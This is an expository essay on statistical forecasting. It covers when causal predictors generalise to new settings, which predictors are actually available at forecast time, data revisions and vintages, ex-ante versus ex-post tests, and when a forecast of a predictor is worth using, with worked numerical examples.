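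The team also tried adding attributes of the films. It accepted that these explained some of the users' behaviour, but found that they did not improve well-tuned collaborative filtering, which predicts one user's ratings from patterns in everybody's. Shmueli writes that the attributes reduced accuracy, but in the quoted passage the team reports only that they did not help. Presumably the ratings already contained most of the same information, since someone who loves a director's work will have rated several of that director's films highly. A study of why people like particular films would almost certainly need the attributes.

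### When the association changes

So far the new cases have resembled the old ones. But if a government imported storks, the birth rate would not rise, and a forecaster who kept using the old equation would predict too many births.

Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that the relationships economists estimate from past data depend partly on how people expect the government to behave, so these relationships can change when policy does. For example, unemployment had often been low when inflation was high. But if a government kept inflation high to reduce unemployment, firms and workers would come to expect the inflation and build it into prices and wages, and the old relationship would no longer hold.

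In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) give a similar example from medicine, vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers expect this effect to be the same in every hospital. Patients on vasopressors are also more likely to die, because doctors give the drugs to severely ill people, but the strength of this association depends on how readily each hospital prescribes them.

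In 2016 Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen based a statistical method on the idea that causal relationships are more stable than other associations. The relationship between an outcome and all its direct causes stays the same when those causes or other variables change, as long as the process that produces the outcome does not. A model that uses only the direct causes then has the smallest worst-case error over all such changes, however large. This guarantee is useful when drastic changes are expected, but another model may predict better when the changes are mild.

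*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives an example simple enough to calculate by hand. A disease score Y is the sum of two causes plus noise. Each of two symptoms equals Y plus its own noise, and every noise term has a variance of 1. In the new population, both causes and one of the symptoms are t units higher than before for reasons unrelated to Y, while the other symptom's relationship to Y is unchanged.

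In the original population, the best prediction from the causes and both symptoms is the average of three numbers: the sum of the causes, the first symptom and the second symptom. If one symptom reads t units too high, the prediction rises by t/3, which adds t²/9 to the expected squared error.

| Predictors | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
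| Causes and the stable symptom | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Causes and both symptoms | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |

The full model is best until t reaches about 1.2. For larger changes, the model with the stable symptom is best, though the full model still beats the causes alone until t is about 2.4. The stable symptom is an effect of the disease, so a predictor can be reliable in a new setting without being a cause. However, it is hard to know beforehand which symptom will be stable.

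### Do causal predictors work better in new settings?

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They trained models on one group of people or places and tested them on another. For each task, they picked out the features that almost certainly influence the outcome, and a broader set that arguably do. For diabetes, the narrow set consisted of sex, education, marital status and past smoking. The broader set added features such as obesity and diet, which may affect diabetes but people may also change after a diagnosis.

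On all 16 tasks, models using every available feature matched or beat the causal models in the new setting, allowing for sampling error. The broader causal set also did at least as well as the narrow one. In all five tasks where Nastl and Hardt could identify effects of the outcome, adding those effects to the causal features improved accuracy in the new setting. For diabetes, the effects included high blood pressure and heart disease, which could serve as predictors because the task was to identify people who already had diabetes.

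The narrow causal sets were often very small. For predicting deaths in hospital, Nastl and Hardt compared five causal features with a full set of 7,491. On seven tasks, the models using the narrow set did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone. These results are strong evidence against discarding most of a dataset, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a modeller knew and measured all the causes.

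In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined three of the tasks where causal models did worst. Many of the features labelled causal, including place of birth and race in predicting income, had some of the least stable relationships with the outcome, while those of many non-causal features barely changed. Machlanski and colleagues suspect that some features were mislabelled or that there were unmeasured confounders. In their own simulation, the model using all features predicted better than the causal model when nothing changed, but worse when the relationship between the non-causal features and the outcome reversed.

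This defends the theory but makes it somewhat less useful. If careful researchers with access to the medical and social science literature cannot tell which features will be stable, a forecaster with less time is unlikely to do better by selecting causes.

Hidden confounders may also explain why extra features improve predictions. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, simulated several environments that differed in the average level of an unobserved variable. Within each environment the outcome rose with the predictor, but in a regression on the pooled data it fell as the predictor rose. Adding a feature that carried information about the hidden variable improved predictions in new environments, even though the feature did not cause the outcome.

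Using causal ideas while keeping all the predictors has worked better. Londschien and colleagues studied 400,000 intensive-care patients in nine databases from the United States, Europe and China. Their method, anchor regression, keeps all the predictors but penalises a model if its average error differs from one database to another. When they predicted creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function) a day ahead, the penalty reduced squared error by about 1% for several databases and about 3% for a Chinese children's hospital, which differed most from the rest.

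For some databases, matching those gains with a model trained only on local patients would have required about twice as many patients. But the gains depend on choosing a suitable penalty strength, and the usual method gave values that were too low for the most unusual hospitals.

*CAFE* (2026) also reports a benefit from using an approximate causal structure to guide the construction of new features from existing ones. Its models kept between 91.4% and 95.2% of their original performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 data to 2018 data. In two of these three tests, a rival system guided by correlations did worse than the raw features. The comparison supports using causal knowledge as a guide, but it doesn't test a model restricted to causes.

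A forecaster who has even a few outcomes from the new setting can check which predictors still work there. Kostin and colleagues devised a procedure that uses such cases to choose among models trained on the old data. The number of cases it needs is roughly inversely proportional to the difference in error between the models, and they prove that no method can reliably succeed with substantially fewer. In their disease example, four cases were enough when the change was very small or very large. For changes in between, the procedure did noticeably better with eight.

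These studies give little support to a general rule of removing variables that are not causes from predictive models. They do support testing a model on data from places or periods unlike those it was fitted to, and being suspicious of any predictor whose association with the outcome depends on a policy or habit that may change.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Sometimes using the forecast causes the change. Nastl and Hardt mention predicting deaths from pneumonia as a task where causal methods may help. In the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat those at low risk as outpatients. As Rich Caruana and colleagues recounted in 2015, one of the models assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care,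 where treatment made them less likely to die than other patients.

Suppose a hospital gives asthmatic patients intensive care and 5% of them die, but 20% would die if treated at home. Among other patients, 10% die. A model fitted to the hospital's records will correctly predict a lower risk for asthmatic patients than for the others. If the hospital sends asthmatic patients home because of this prediction, their risk will be 20%, four times what the model predicted.

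Restricting the model to causes would not solve this problem, because asthma was a cause. It came before the pneumonia and affected the patients' chances of survival, partly by changing their treatment. The hospital needs to know how likely each patient is to die if sent home, which is a causal question even though the answer is a prediction. Answering it requires either records of similar patients treated at home or assumptions about how patients would have fared at home.

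The problem can continue after the hospital starts using a model. If staff give extra care to every patient the model puts at high risk, fewer of them will die. When a modeller later refits the model to the new records, the characteristics that put those patients at high risk may look safe, and the next version will then stop identifying the patients who most need help. To detect this, the hospital has to record which patients received extra care because of a forecast.

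## When a predictor counts as available

Suppose a firm forecasts its June sales at the end of March. The end of March is the forecast origin, which is when the firm makes the forecast. The horizon, the number of periods from the origin to the period being forecast, is three months. The firm wants to use recent values of several predictors, but how recent they can be depends on when each value comes out.

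Call the forecast origin t and the horizon h, so that the target period is t + h. A value from L periods before the target describes period t + h − L. If values come out d periods after the period they describe (the publication delay), this one comes out in period t + h − L + d. The firm has it in time only if

t + h − L + d ≤ t

which simplifies to

L ≥ h + d

The delay is negative for anything the firm knows in advance. For the June forecast, h is 3:

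| Predictor | d | Smallest usable lag L | Latest usable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official series published two months late | 2 | 5 | January |
| The firm's own sales, known at the end of each month | 0 | 3 | March |
| Advertising budget fixed one month ahead | −1 | 2 | April |
| Promotions fixed four months ahead | −4 | −1 | July |

A value with a negative lag describes a period after the target. A July promotion can help forecast June sales because some customers will wait for it.

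A value can pass this test and still be of little use. *Causal models and predictors* points out that a firm that knows its advertising spending only one month ahead can use it only for forecasts one month ahead. The rule gives the same result if the forecaster wants the target month's advertising, since h + d = 1 − 1 = 0. For a forecast three months ahead, the latest advertising figure available would be from two months before the target. In that paper's sales data, even the previous month's advertising has a correlation of 0.00 with sales, so an older figure would probably add nothing.

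### Counting the periods

The delay has to include all the time that passes before the forecaster can use the number. If a figure comes out on the afternoon of the forecast and the forecaster runs the model in the morning, the delay is one period longer than the release date suggests. In *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator*, Reich, Wang and colleagues (2023) simulated forecasts made every Monday with data up to and including that Monday. They acknowledge that a forecaster at the time would have had one to three fewer days of data, because health agencies don't usually release Monday's counts on Monday. When the delay varies, the forecaster can assume the longest one or, better, look up when each value came out.

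Horizons are also easy to miscount, because economists often measure them from the last month of data instead of from the day of the forecast. Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Real-Time Data*, tested forecasts of US industrial production "one month ahead". Until November 2000, the data they used came out two months late, so a forecast for June used figures up to May, which arrived in July, after June had ended. Measured from July, when the forecast could be made, the horizon was −1 month, and the rule gives a smallest lag of −1 + 2 = 1 month, which is the lag they used. Forecasting a month that has ended can still be valuable if its official figure is not out yet, but it is easier than forecasting next month.

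### Earlier, known, both or neither

Chronological precedence and ex-ante availability together sort the possible predictors of June's sales into four groups:

| | Known at the end of March | Not known at the end of March |
|---|---|---|
| Happens before June | January's sales | A competitor's price cut in May |
| Happens in June or later | A public holiday in June, a promotion planned for July | June's weather, complaints in July about goods bought in June |

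Someone explaining June's sales afterwards should consider the competitor's price cut, but the forecaster can't use it, just as the wine forecaster couldn't use the barrel. The forecaster also can't use an earlier event if news of it arrives too late. If the competitor had cut its prices in February and the firm found out only in April, the forecaster still couldn't have used the cut.

The complaints in July cannot help to explain or predict June's sales. June's weather could help to explain them, even though monthly totals do not show which came first, because a hot day can affect sales on the same day.

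Shmueli writes that a predictor must precede the outcome and be available when the modeller makes the prediction. The holiday and the July promotion do not fit this rule well. The promotion comes after June's sales, but the forecaster can still use it. Diagnosis is a second exception, because the disease comes before the symptoms that the doctor uses to predict it.

Her defender could reply that the information comes first, even when the event does not. The firm had decided on the July promotion by the end of March, before June's sales. This is true, but it makes the requirement of precedence redundant. Somebody must already have learned or decided whatever a forecaster knows at the forecast origin, and the outcome comes later, so availability guarantees that the information precedes the outcome. In diagnosis, the symptoms don't precede the disease, so the defender would have to say that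 they precede the doctor's discovery of it. It seems simpler to say that a predictive modeller only has to check availability.

The reply also shows that the predictor is the planned promotion. The forecaster in March knows only the firm's plan, and firms sometimes change their plans. Suppose a promotion adds 50 units to sales when it takes place, but the firm cancels one in five. A model fitted to a record of the promotions that took place will add 50 units for every planned promotion, when the average increase is 40. To avoid this, the modeller needs a record of what the firm was planning at each past forecast origin, including the promotions it later cancelled. The same goes for budgets, since firms do not always spend what they planned to.

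### Bidders on eBay

In the study of coin auctions on eBay, the researchers explained the logarithm of the final price by the coin's book value, the opening bid, whether the seller set a secret reserve price, the auction's length, and the seller's positive and negative ratings. They left out the number of bidders because they considered it endogenous, and Shmueli reports that they checked this by regressing the number of bids on the other variables. For instance, a low opening bid may attract more bidders, who then push up the price. Holding the number of bidders fixed would hide that part of the opening bid's effect.

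All the variables kept in the equation are settled before anyone bids, so it could also be used to make a forecast when the auction opens. A forecaster who waits until halfway through can add the number of bidders so far, but has to fit the model using the number of bidders at the halfway point of past auctions.

Suppose a typical auction has four bidders by halfway and ten by the end. If a model fitted to final totals were given the halfway count, it would predict too low a price, because an auction that ends with four bidders is an unpopular one. Shmueli adds that how the price and the number of bidders have changed up to that point is an even better predictor than the current number of bidders.

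Buyers rate a seller after a sale, so if a researcher collects the seller's ratings weeks later, they may include feedback on the auction whose price the model is supposed to predict.

### Company accounts

Some explanatory studies also require information to be available in time. In the early 1990s, the economists Eugene Fama and Kenneth French used figures from company accounts to study why some companies' shares earn higher returns than others. They matched the accounts for financial years ending in one calendar year with share returns from July of the next year to the following June. The gap between the end of the financial year and the first return is six months for a company whose year ends in December and seventeen months for one whose year ends in January. American companies then had ninety days to file their annual accounts, and some filed late, so even the six-month gap left a margin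 for delay.

The profits in the accounts had already been earned by 1 January, but investors couldn't respond to the figures until they had seen them. If the accounts affect share prices by informing investors, the cause is the publication of the figures, and an explanatory model should use the publication date. Fama and French could have started measuring returns on 1 January if only the order of events mattered. Because they waited, an investor could also have chosen shares in this way at the time.

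A fixed gap is convenient because the researcher doesn't need to know when each company published its accounts, but it leaves out information people already had. For example, it matches returns in May 1993 with accounts for 1991, although most companies with a December year-end would have published their 1992 accounts by then. The gap also doesn't address figures that companies later correct.

### Figures that change after publication

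Statistical agencies often publish a provisional figure and revise it as more information arrives. A vintage is the version of a dataset as it stood on a given date. The invented growth rates below come out two months after the month they describe, and each column is a vintage:

| Month described | March vintage | April vintage | May vintage |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| February | not yet out | 0.9 | 1.3 |
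| March | not yet out | not yet out | 0.4 |

A forecaster in April had 1.6 for January and 0.9 for February. Someone testing the model later, with only the May vintage, might apply the rule L ≥ h + d correctly and remove the figure for March. The test would still use 1.5 for January and 1.3 for February, which nobody had in April. Using the first published figure for every month would also be wrong, because the agency had revised January's from 2.0 to 1.6 by April.

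For each past forecast origin, a realistic test therefore fits the model to the vintage that existed then and forecasts from that vintage's latest values. Delphi's *Forecasting and Time-Series Models*, a set of slides by an epidemic forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, gives code for this procedure. The tester may still score the forecasts against the final figures, as Heij and colleagues did, because those are the best record of what happened.

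Revisions can be large. Heij and colleagues report that the annualised growth rate of US industrial production in the second half of 2007 was revised from 0.8% in the first release to 2.2% in the last. Some figures changed more than ten years after they were first published. The correlation between first and final figures was 0.85 for monthly growth in industrial production. It was only 0.55 for monthly growth in an index that combines production with employment, income and sales, but 0.83 for the index's growth over six months.

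Epidemic data can be just as changeable. In the Delphi slides, Alaska's COVID-19 case rate for 1 April 2020 is 1.80 in the version published the next day, 1.78 in a version from May, 1.11 on 28 October, and 1.80 again on 29 October. Comparing only the first and last figures would miss the revisions in between, but a forecaster who downloaded the data on 28 October got a number almost 40% lower.

### The US leading index in real time

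The best-known test of how much revisions matter concerns the US composite leading index, which combines series that tend to turn before the whole economy does, such as building permits, share prices and new claims for unemployment insurance. Earlier researchers had judged the index using revised data. In *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, Diebold and Rudebusch (1991) made each forecast only from earlier data, using the provisional and partly revised values available at the time. They found "a substantial deterioration of forecasting performance".

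Heij and colleagues report that the index considerably improved forecasts of industrial production when revised data were used. With the original data from the 1970s and 1980s, the improvement disappeared, and in many cases a simple autoregressive model, which predicts a series from its own past values, gave the best forecasts.

Diebold and Rudebusch suspected that changes in the index's components were partly responsible. Its compilers occasionally replace component series and recalculate the index for earlier years. If they choose the new series because they would have signalled past recessions, the recalculated index will look like a better predictor than the version forecasters had at the time. This would happen even if nobody revised the data in the component series.

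McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2003), in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index*, tested this explanation for 1989 to 2002, a period that included a major overhaul of the index in 1996. They compared the index as originally published with versions that kept the same components throughout. Both improved forecasts of the broader index of production, employment, income and sales, so McGuckin and Ozyildirim concluded that changes in composition did not account for the earlier failure. They worked for the Conference Board, which publishes the index, and found no evidence that its compilers had chosen components to fit past data. But they acknowledged that the 1996 overhaul removed two false recession signals from the historical record, and that they couldn't entirely rule out such selection.

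For 1989 to 2009, Heij and colleagues found almost the opposite of both earlier results. In real time, the leading index reduced the mean squared error of forecasts of industrial production by 10–15% compared with an autoregressive model. Combining the same ten component series differently reduced it by 15–20%. But the leading index did not improve forecasts of the broader index.

They suggest that a later study by McGuckin, Ozyildirim and Victor Zarnowitz (2007) found otherwise because it was not fully in real time. Most of its models predicted growth over several months using values from within those months. For example, a forecast made at the end of December for growth over the six months to June has a horizon of six months, so even a series with no publication delay must be lagged by at least six months. A model with a lag of three months uses values up to March, which already contain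 information about half of the growth it is meant to forecast.

Heij and colleagues also criticized Diebold and Rudebusch's test for using original values of the leading index but final values of past industrial production. The final values gave the autoregressive model information that no forecaster had at the time, leaving less room for the index to improve the forecast. *Real-time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators* (2011), the journal version of the study by Heij and colleagues, argues that mixing the two kinds of data obscures how well the index predicts.

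It is hard to tell how much this mixture and the different decades each contribute to the disagreement about industrial production. The studies' findings on revisions are more consistent. Every method Heij and colleagues tried forecast considerably better with revised data, so testing on revised data would have made all of them look more accurate than they were.

### COVID-19 forecasts with original and finalised data

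The Delphi group made a more direct comparison by running the same models over the same months with both kinds of data. In *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) forecast case rates in 306 U.S. hospital regions between June and December 2020, 7 to 21 days ahead. Their basic model used the current case rate and the rates one and two weeks earlier. Five other models each added one indicator, such as the share of doctor visits for COVID-like symptoms, survey answers about illness in the community, or Google searches for loss of smell and taste.

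The data sources differed in how quickly they became available and how they were later revised. Case rates came out after one day, but health agencies sometimes revised them unpredictably. In the region around Charlotte, North Carolina, a spike in late September stayed in the data until a correction on 19 October, which also changed the figures for earlier dates. Survey results took two days and hardly changed afterwards. Indicators based on medical insurance claims took three to five days, then changed in a fairly regular way for weeks as late claims arrived.

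For their main results, McDonald and colleagues used the data as they originally stood on each forecast date. In the supplement, they repeated the exercise with finalised data. For forecasts seven days ahead, every model's error was at least 8% larger with the original data than with the finalised data. Their measure of error penalises a forecast range for being wide and for missing the outcome. The difference shrank at longer horizons, where the models relied less on the most recent values. Using the original data affected even the basic model, because agencies revised the case rates too.

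Using finalised data helped some models more than others, which could change their ranking. Two of the indicators measured visits for COVID-like symptoms, using claims from different companies. They performed almost equally well with finalised data, but one was clearly worse with the original data because its early figures were less complete. Someone who chose between them using finalised data would have had no reason to avoid the worse one.

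A researcher also could not fix this with a standard correction for each indicator. The better of those two was the indicator least affected by finalised data when the task was to forecast case rates, but one of the most affected when the task was to predict where cases would rise by at least a quarter in a week.

McDonald and colleagues made an exception for the Google searches. Google began publishing them only in September 2020, with a delay of at least a week, but the researchers used the final values as if they had been available immediately. They argue that Google could have released the data faster and had no reason to revise them. That is a fair way to study how useful search data could be. But with a seven-day delay, a forecast made seven days ahead can only use searches from at least 14 days before the date being forecast, and the model used searches from seven days before. The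 searches were also the only indicator that clearly helped while cases were rising. Forecasters could not have achieved that result in 2020, though they might have with faster data.

Reich and colleagues used finalised data throughout, for a similar reason. They wanted to know whether case counts would help to forecast hospital admissions in California and Massachusetts if the final figures were available immediately. Adding case counts improved the forecasts only slightly and inconsistently. Finalised data usually make a predictor look more useful than it would be in real time, so a predictor that hardly helps with final figures is unlikely to do much better with provisional ones. A large improvement would have been harder to interpret, because forecasters do not have the final figures when they make their forecasts.

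### Training on incomplete figures

Using the right vintage makes a test more realistic and can also reveal a weakness in the model. In any one vintage, the older values have had time to become complete, but the latest have not. The model is therefore fitted mostly to complete values but makes its forecast from incomplete ones.

Suppose that the first figure for visits to doctors always includes 60% of the visits that insurers eventually record, and that the number of cases a week later equals the complete number of visits. A model fitted to complete figures will have a coefficient of 1. If there are 100 visits this week, the first figure will be 60, and the model will predict 60 cases instead of 100. A modeller who has kept the first figures from past weeks can fit the model to those instead. The coefficient will then be 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and the prediction will be correct.

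This works only if the first figure includes a steady share of the total. It suits insurance claims better than the case rates in Charlotte, where nobody could have predicted the correction. McDonald and colleagues recommend a related approach for claims, which is to estimate the complete value first and use that estimate as the predictor.

### Reconstructing what was known

Such tests require old vintages of the data, but many organisations overwrite them. In *Back to the Future*, Rosenfeld, Jhon and Van Dyke (2024) recall that Delphi, which has worked on epidemic forecasting since 2012, spent much of its time in its early years finding and reconstructing data to establish "what was known when".

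According to *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators*, the group's later database stores every value with the date of the events it measures, such as tests or doctor visits, and the date the group issued it. When the group revises a value, the database keeps the old one and adds the new one with the same event date and a later issue date. The value known on 1 June for any event date is therefore the latest one issued on or before 1 June. For Alaska's case rate on 1 April, that would be the 1.78 issued in May.

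This works like the two dates for an insurance claim or a wound-care observation, except that here one event can have many values. The researcher still has to request the right date, because the database returns the latest version of everything by default. That version is convenient for studying what happened, but it would give a forecasting model the revised figures.

When a source has kept no past versions of its data, researchers can sometimes recover them from elsewhere. *Accurately backtesting forecasters*, a guide to Delphi's software, uses Canadian case data from a volunteer project that published its files on GitHub, a site that records every change to a file. The Delphi researchers built a history of the data from those changes. If no such record exists, a researcher can assume a fixed delay, as Fama and French did. This removes values published too late but leaves the revisions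 in, so the results will probably still look too good.

Roni Rosenfeld of Delphi told Carnegie Mellon University that anyone who trains a forecasting model on finalised data is "cheating". The word seems too harsh for researchers like Reich and colleagues, who explained what they had done and why, but it is fair if the researcher presents the result as the accuracy a forecaster would have had at the time.

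### Predictors missing for some cases

A predictor can be available for most cases and missing for a few. A patient may not have had a blood test, or a region may be late with its report. A modeller can leave out a small number of incomplete cases when fitting a model but, as Warren Sarle pointed out in 1998, can't leave out an incomplete case that needs a prediction.

Shmueli describes Maytal Saar-Tsechansky and Foster Provost's solution, which is to fit several "reduced" models, each without some of the predictors. For each new case, the modeller uses the model that needs only the values available for that case.

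Suppose y = x₁ + x₂ + ε, where both predictors have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, the correlation between them is 0.8, and the noise also has a variance of 1. With plenty of data to fit the models, the expected squared errors are:

| Values available | Prediction | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | 1.00 |
| x₁ only, with x₂ replaced by its average | x₁ | 2.00 |
| x₁ only, with a reduced model | 1.8x₁ | 1.36 |

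The reduced model does better than filling in the average because it uses the information x₁ gives about x₂. In this simple case, the modeller would get the same prediction by estimating x₂ from x₁ and putting the estimate into the full model. Ten predictors that might each be missing can produce 1,024 combinations, each with its own model, but the modeller can fit each model when a case first needs it.

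Shmueli considers the method clearly unsuitable for explanation. The coefficient on x₁ is 1 for some cases and 1.8 for others, although the effect of x₁ is the same for all. This does no harm in prediction, because each coefficient is right for the information available.

Publication delays create the same kind of gap at the end of a dataset, where some series stop a month before the others. Three of the ten components of the Conference Board's leading index came out a month later than the rest, and until late 2000 the Board waited for them before publishing the index. Since then, as Heij and colleagues explain, it has forecast the missing month of each late series from that series' own past, which lets it publish the index a month earlier.

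## Predictors measured in the same period as the outcome

When one of its component series is late, the Conference Board has to estimate a single missing month. Forecasters have a larger gap to fill if their model relies on a coincident predictor, which describes the same period as the outcome. Shmueli's example is a model of airfares:

Airfareₜ = f(OilPriceₜ)

A model that relates airfares to the oil price in the same period might help to explain why fares rose last year, because airlines spend a lot on fuel. But Shmueli considers it unsuitable for predicting future fares, because the forecaster doesn't know the future oil price. A coincident predictor has a lag of zero, which the rule L ≥ h + d permits only if the forecaster knows the value at least h periods in advance, as with public holidays.

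### Ex-ante and ex-post forecasts

Suppose a modeller fits the airfare model to data up to December 2024 and wants to know how well it forecasts fares in 2025. The modeller could wait until the year is over and enter the actual oil prices. This produces ex-post forecasts, which use the realised values of the predictors but not of the outcome, so the modeller must estimate the coefficients without any fares from 2025. An ex-ante forecast uses only information available at the forecast origin, so the modeller would have to enter oil price forecasts made by December 2024.

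According to *Forecasting with regression*, part of a forecasting textbook, comparing ex-ante and ex-post forecasts helps to separate the sources of error. If the ex-post forecasts are accurate and the ex-ante forecasts are not, the error comes from the predictions of the oil price. If both are poor, the problem is the model itself. The two forecasts are identical for the textbook's model of Australian beer production, whose only predictors are a time trend and the quarter of the year.

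Ex-post forecasts can make a model look more accurate than it would be using only information available beforehand. If a firm increases its advertising halfway through a month because sales are good, the month's total advertising spending partly reflects that month's sales. A model that uses this total will forecast the month's sales more accurately than one that uses the advertising budget as it stood on the first of the month.

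### Exchange rates

The best-known ex-post test in economics concerns exchange rates. By the late 1970s, economists had several models that explained the dollar's value by differences between American and foreign money supplies, incomes, interest rates and expected inflation. One model also included trade balances. These models fitted past data reasonably well.

Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, tested three exchange rate models on the dollar's rate against the mark, the pound, the yen and a weighted average of currencies. They fitted each model to monthly data from March 1973 to November 1976 and forecast the exchange rate up to twelve months ahead. They then added data one month at a time, refitting the model and forecasting again each time, until June 1981. In each forecast, they used the values of the money supplies, interest rates and other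 predictors that later occurred.

They did this to give the models the benefit of the doubt, since a model that explained exchange rates well could still forecast them badly if its predictors were hard to forecast. Even with realised values, none of the models in the main comparison had a smaller typical error than a random walk, which predicts no change from today's exchange rate. Some variants did slightly better for a particular currency and horizon, but none did so consistently. The random walk was not accurate either. For the yen, its root mean squared error was 3.7% at one month and 18.3% at twelve.

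Poor coefficient estimates might also have explained the models' failure. In a companion chapter, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), Meese and Rogoff replaced the estimated coefficients with a wide range of values from economic theory and earlier studies. The models still failed to beat the random walk at horizons of less than a year. The most likely explanation was then a flaw in the models themselves, although Meese and Rogoff could not identify a single faulty assumption.

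The models had information that no real forecaster would have had, so their failure was strong evidence against them. Success in such a test is harder to interpret, as a later study of oil and the Canadian dollar shows. Canada exports a lot of oil, and its currency tends to strengthen when oil prices rise. In *Can oil prices forecast exchange rates?*, Ferraro, Rogoff and Rossi (2015) related daily changes in the Canadian–US dollar exchange rate to changes in the oil price from 1984 to 2010.

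| Oil price used | Mean squared error relative to a random walk |
|---|---|
| Same day's change | 0.91 to 0.94 |
| Previous day's change | about 0.99 |

The model predicted the exchange rate clearly better than the random walk when it used the same day's oil price. It was not significantly better over the whole period when it used the previous day's price, though it was significantly better for a time around 2006 and 2007. Ferraro and colleagues found similar same-day relationships between the Norwegian krone and oil, the South African rand and gold, and the Chilean peso and copper. They suggest that the exchange rate responds to commodity prices immediately, in which case the previous day's price would be of little use for predicting it.

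Using realised prices made sense because past changes in the oil price are poor predictors of future changes. A test using only lagged prices could therefore find nothing even if oil and the exchange rate moved closely together. The same-day test is better for studying their relationship, although it doesn't show which market influenced the other.

Ferraro and colleagues add that anyone with a good forecast of oil prices could use it to forecast the exchange rate. But even a perfect forecast of the next day's oil price would have reduced the mean squared error of the exchange-rate forecast by only 6–9%, or the typical error by about 3–5%. The advantage was weaker in monthly data, and they found none in quarterly data with their main test.

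The models that Meese and Rogoff rejected fit more recent data better. In *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, Engel and Wu (2024) combined the traditional predictors with measures of global financial risk and demand for liquid dollar assets. From 1999 to 2023, their model accounted for between a quarter and two fifths of the monthly variation in the dollar's rate against seven currencies. In tests like those of Meese and Rogoff, it did not beat the random walk in the early decades but later did. Engel and Wu attribute the improvement to central banks' adoption of inflation targets, which made self-fulfilling expectations less able to move exchange rates. These results strengthen the case for the models as explanations, but a currency trader would still need to know next month's interest rates and financial risk to forecast with them.

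### The cost of forecasting the predictor

To fix the airfare model, Shmueli suggests either forecasting the oil price separately and entering the forecast into the model, or replacing the current oil price with an earlier one.

How much accuracy the forecaster loses by entering a forecast depends on how good it is. Suppose that

y = 0.5x + e

where x and e are independent and have means of zero. The standard deviation of x is 10, that of e is 3, and the modeller knows that the coefficient is 0.5.

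If the forecaster knows x, the only error is e, and the mean squared error is 3² = 9. If the forecaster knows only the mean of x and uses that, the error is 0.5x + e, and the mean squared error is 0.25 × 100 + 9 = 34.

Now suppose the forecaster has an unbiased forecast of x, equal to x + u, where u is an error independent of both x and e. Entering this forecast into the equation gives 0.5x + 0.5u. The error in forecasting y is therefore e − 0.5u, and if u has a standard deviation of s, the mean squared error is

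9 + 0.25s²

This is 18 if s is 6 and 45 if s is 12. Using the worse forecast of x does more harm than ignoring x.

The break-even point is where s equals 10, the standard deviation of x. For this equation, entering a forecast of x helps only if the forecast has a smaller mean squared error than the mean of x. Richard Ashley proved more generally in 1983 that if the mean squared error of a predictor's forecast exceeds the predictor's variance, a model that leaves the predictor out will do at least as well as one that uses the forecast. A forecast that is better than the mean can still fail to improve a real model. *Testing for the usefulness of forecasts*, a paper from 2011, develops three formal tests of Ashley's criterion.

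A forecaster can still get something out of the worse forecast of x by giving it less weight. The best weight is the variance of x divided by the variance of the forecast. If s is 12, this is 100/(100 + 144), or about 0.41, so the coefficient falls from 0.5 to about 0.20:

| Information about x | Mean squared error with a coefficient of 0.5 | Mean squared error with the best coefficient |
|---|---|---|
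| Actual value | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Forecast with s = 6 | 18.0 | 15.6 |
| Forecast with s = 12 | 45.0 | 23.8 |
| Mean only | 34.0 | 34.0 |

A modeller who has kept past forecasts of x can estimate the best coefficient by regressing y on those forecasts instead of on the actual values. So a poor forecast is worse than none only if the modeller gives it the same coefficient as the actual value. A coefficient of 0.20 would be wrong in an explanatory model, since the effect of x on y is still 0.5.

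### Cranberries and the weather

An American growers' cooperative, Ocean Spray, needed forecasts of the cranberry harvest to decide how many storage bins to lease. Allen (1984), in *A Note on Forecasting with Econometric Models*, used data from Massachusetts for 1932 to 1979 to study how such forecasts should treat the weather. The basic model contained a time trend and indicators for sprinkler irrigation and wet harvesting, all of which the forecaster knows in advance. Other versions added monthly temperatures:

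| Temperatures added to the basic model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 57.32 |
| February, actual | 49.87 |
| February, forecast | 60.52 |
| December and February, actual | 48.94 |
| December and February, forecast | 62.07 |
| December, February and July, actual | 45.07 |

The model with all three actual temperatures fitted best, and someone explaining past harvests would probably choose it. The model with no weather data was the best of these for a forecast made in December, before the winter's temperatures were known.

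The July forecasts failed Ashley's test because their mean squared error (3.20) exceeded the variance of July temperatures (2.98). The February forecasts passed, with a mean squared error of 15.71 against a variance of 17.19, but they still made the harvest forecast worse. Allen notes that Ashley had warned of such cases. Ashley's own tests suggested that the benefit is always doubtful when the mean squared error is more than about 0.7 times the variance, and the February ratio was 0.91.

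Forecasting February's temperature probably added more error than the table shows. The table uses temperature forecasts made one month ahead, but a forecast made in December had to reach three months ahead, because the latest complete figures were for November.

A reviewer suggested estimating the coefficients from forecast temperatures. Allen replied that bad forecasts would tend to get insignificant coefficients, so the modeller would drop them anyway. The calculation above suggests that reducing their weight could work slightly better than dropping them, but forecasts this close to the average temperature added little. Allen's advice was to start with the basic model and add each temperature once it was known.

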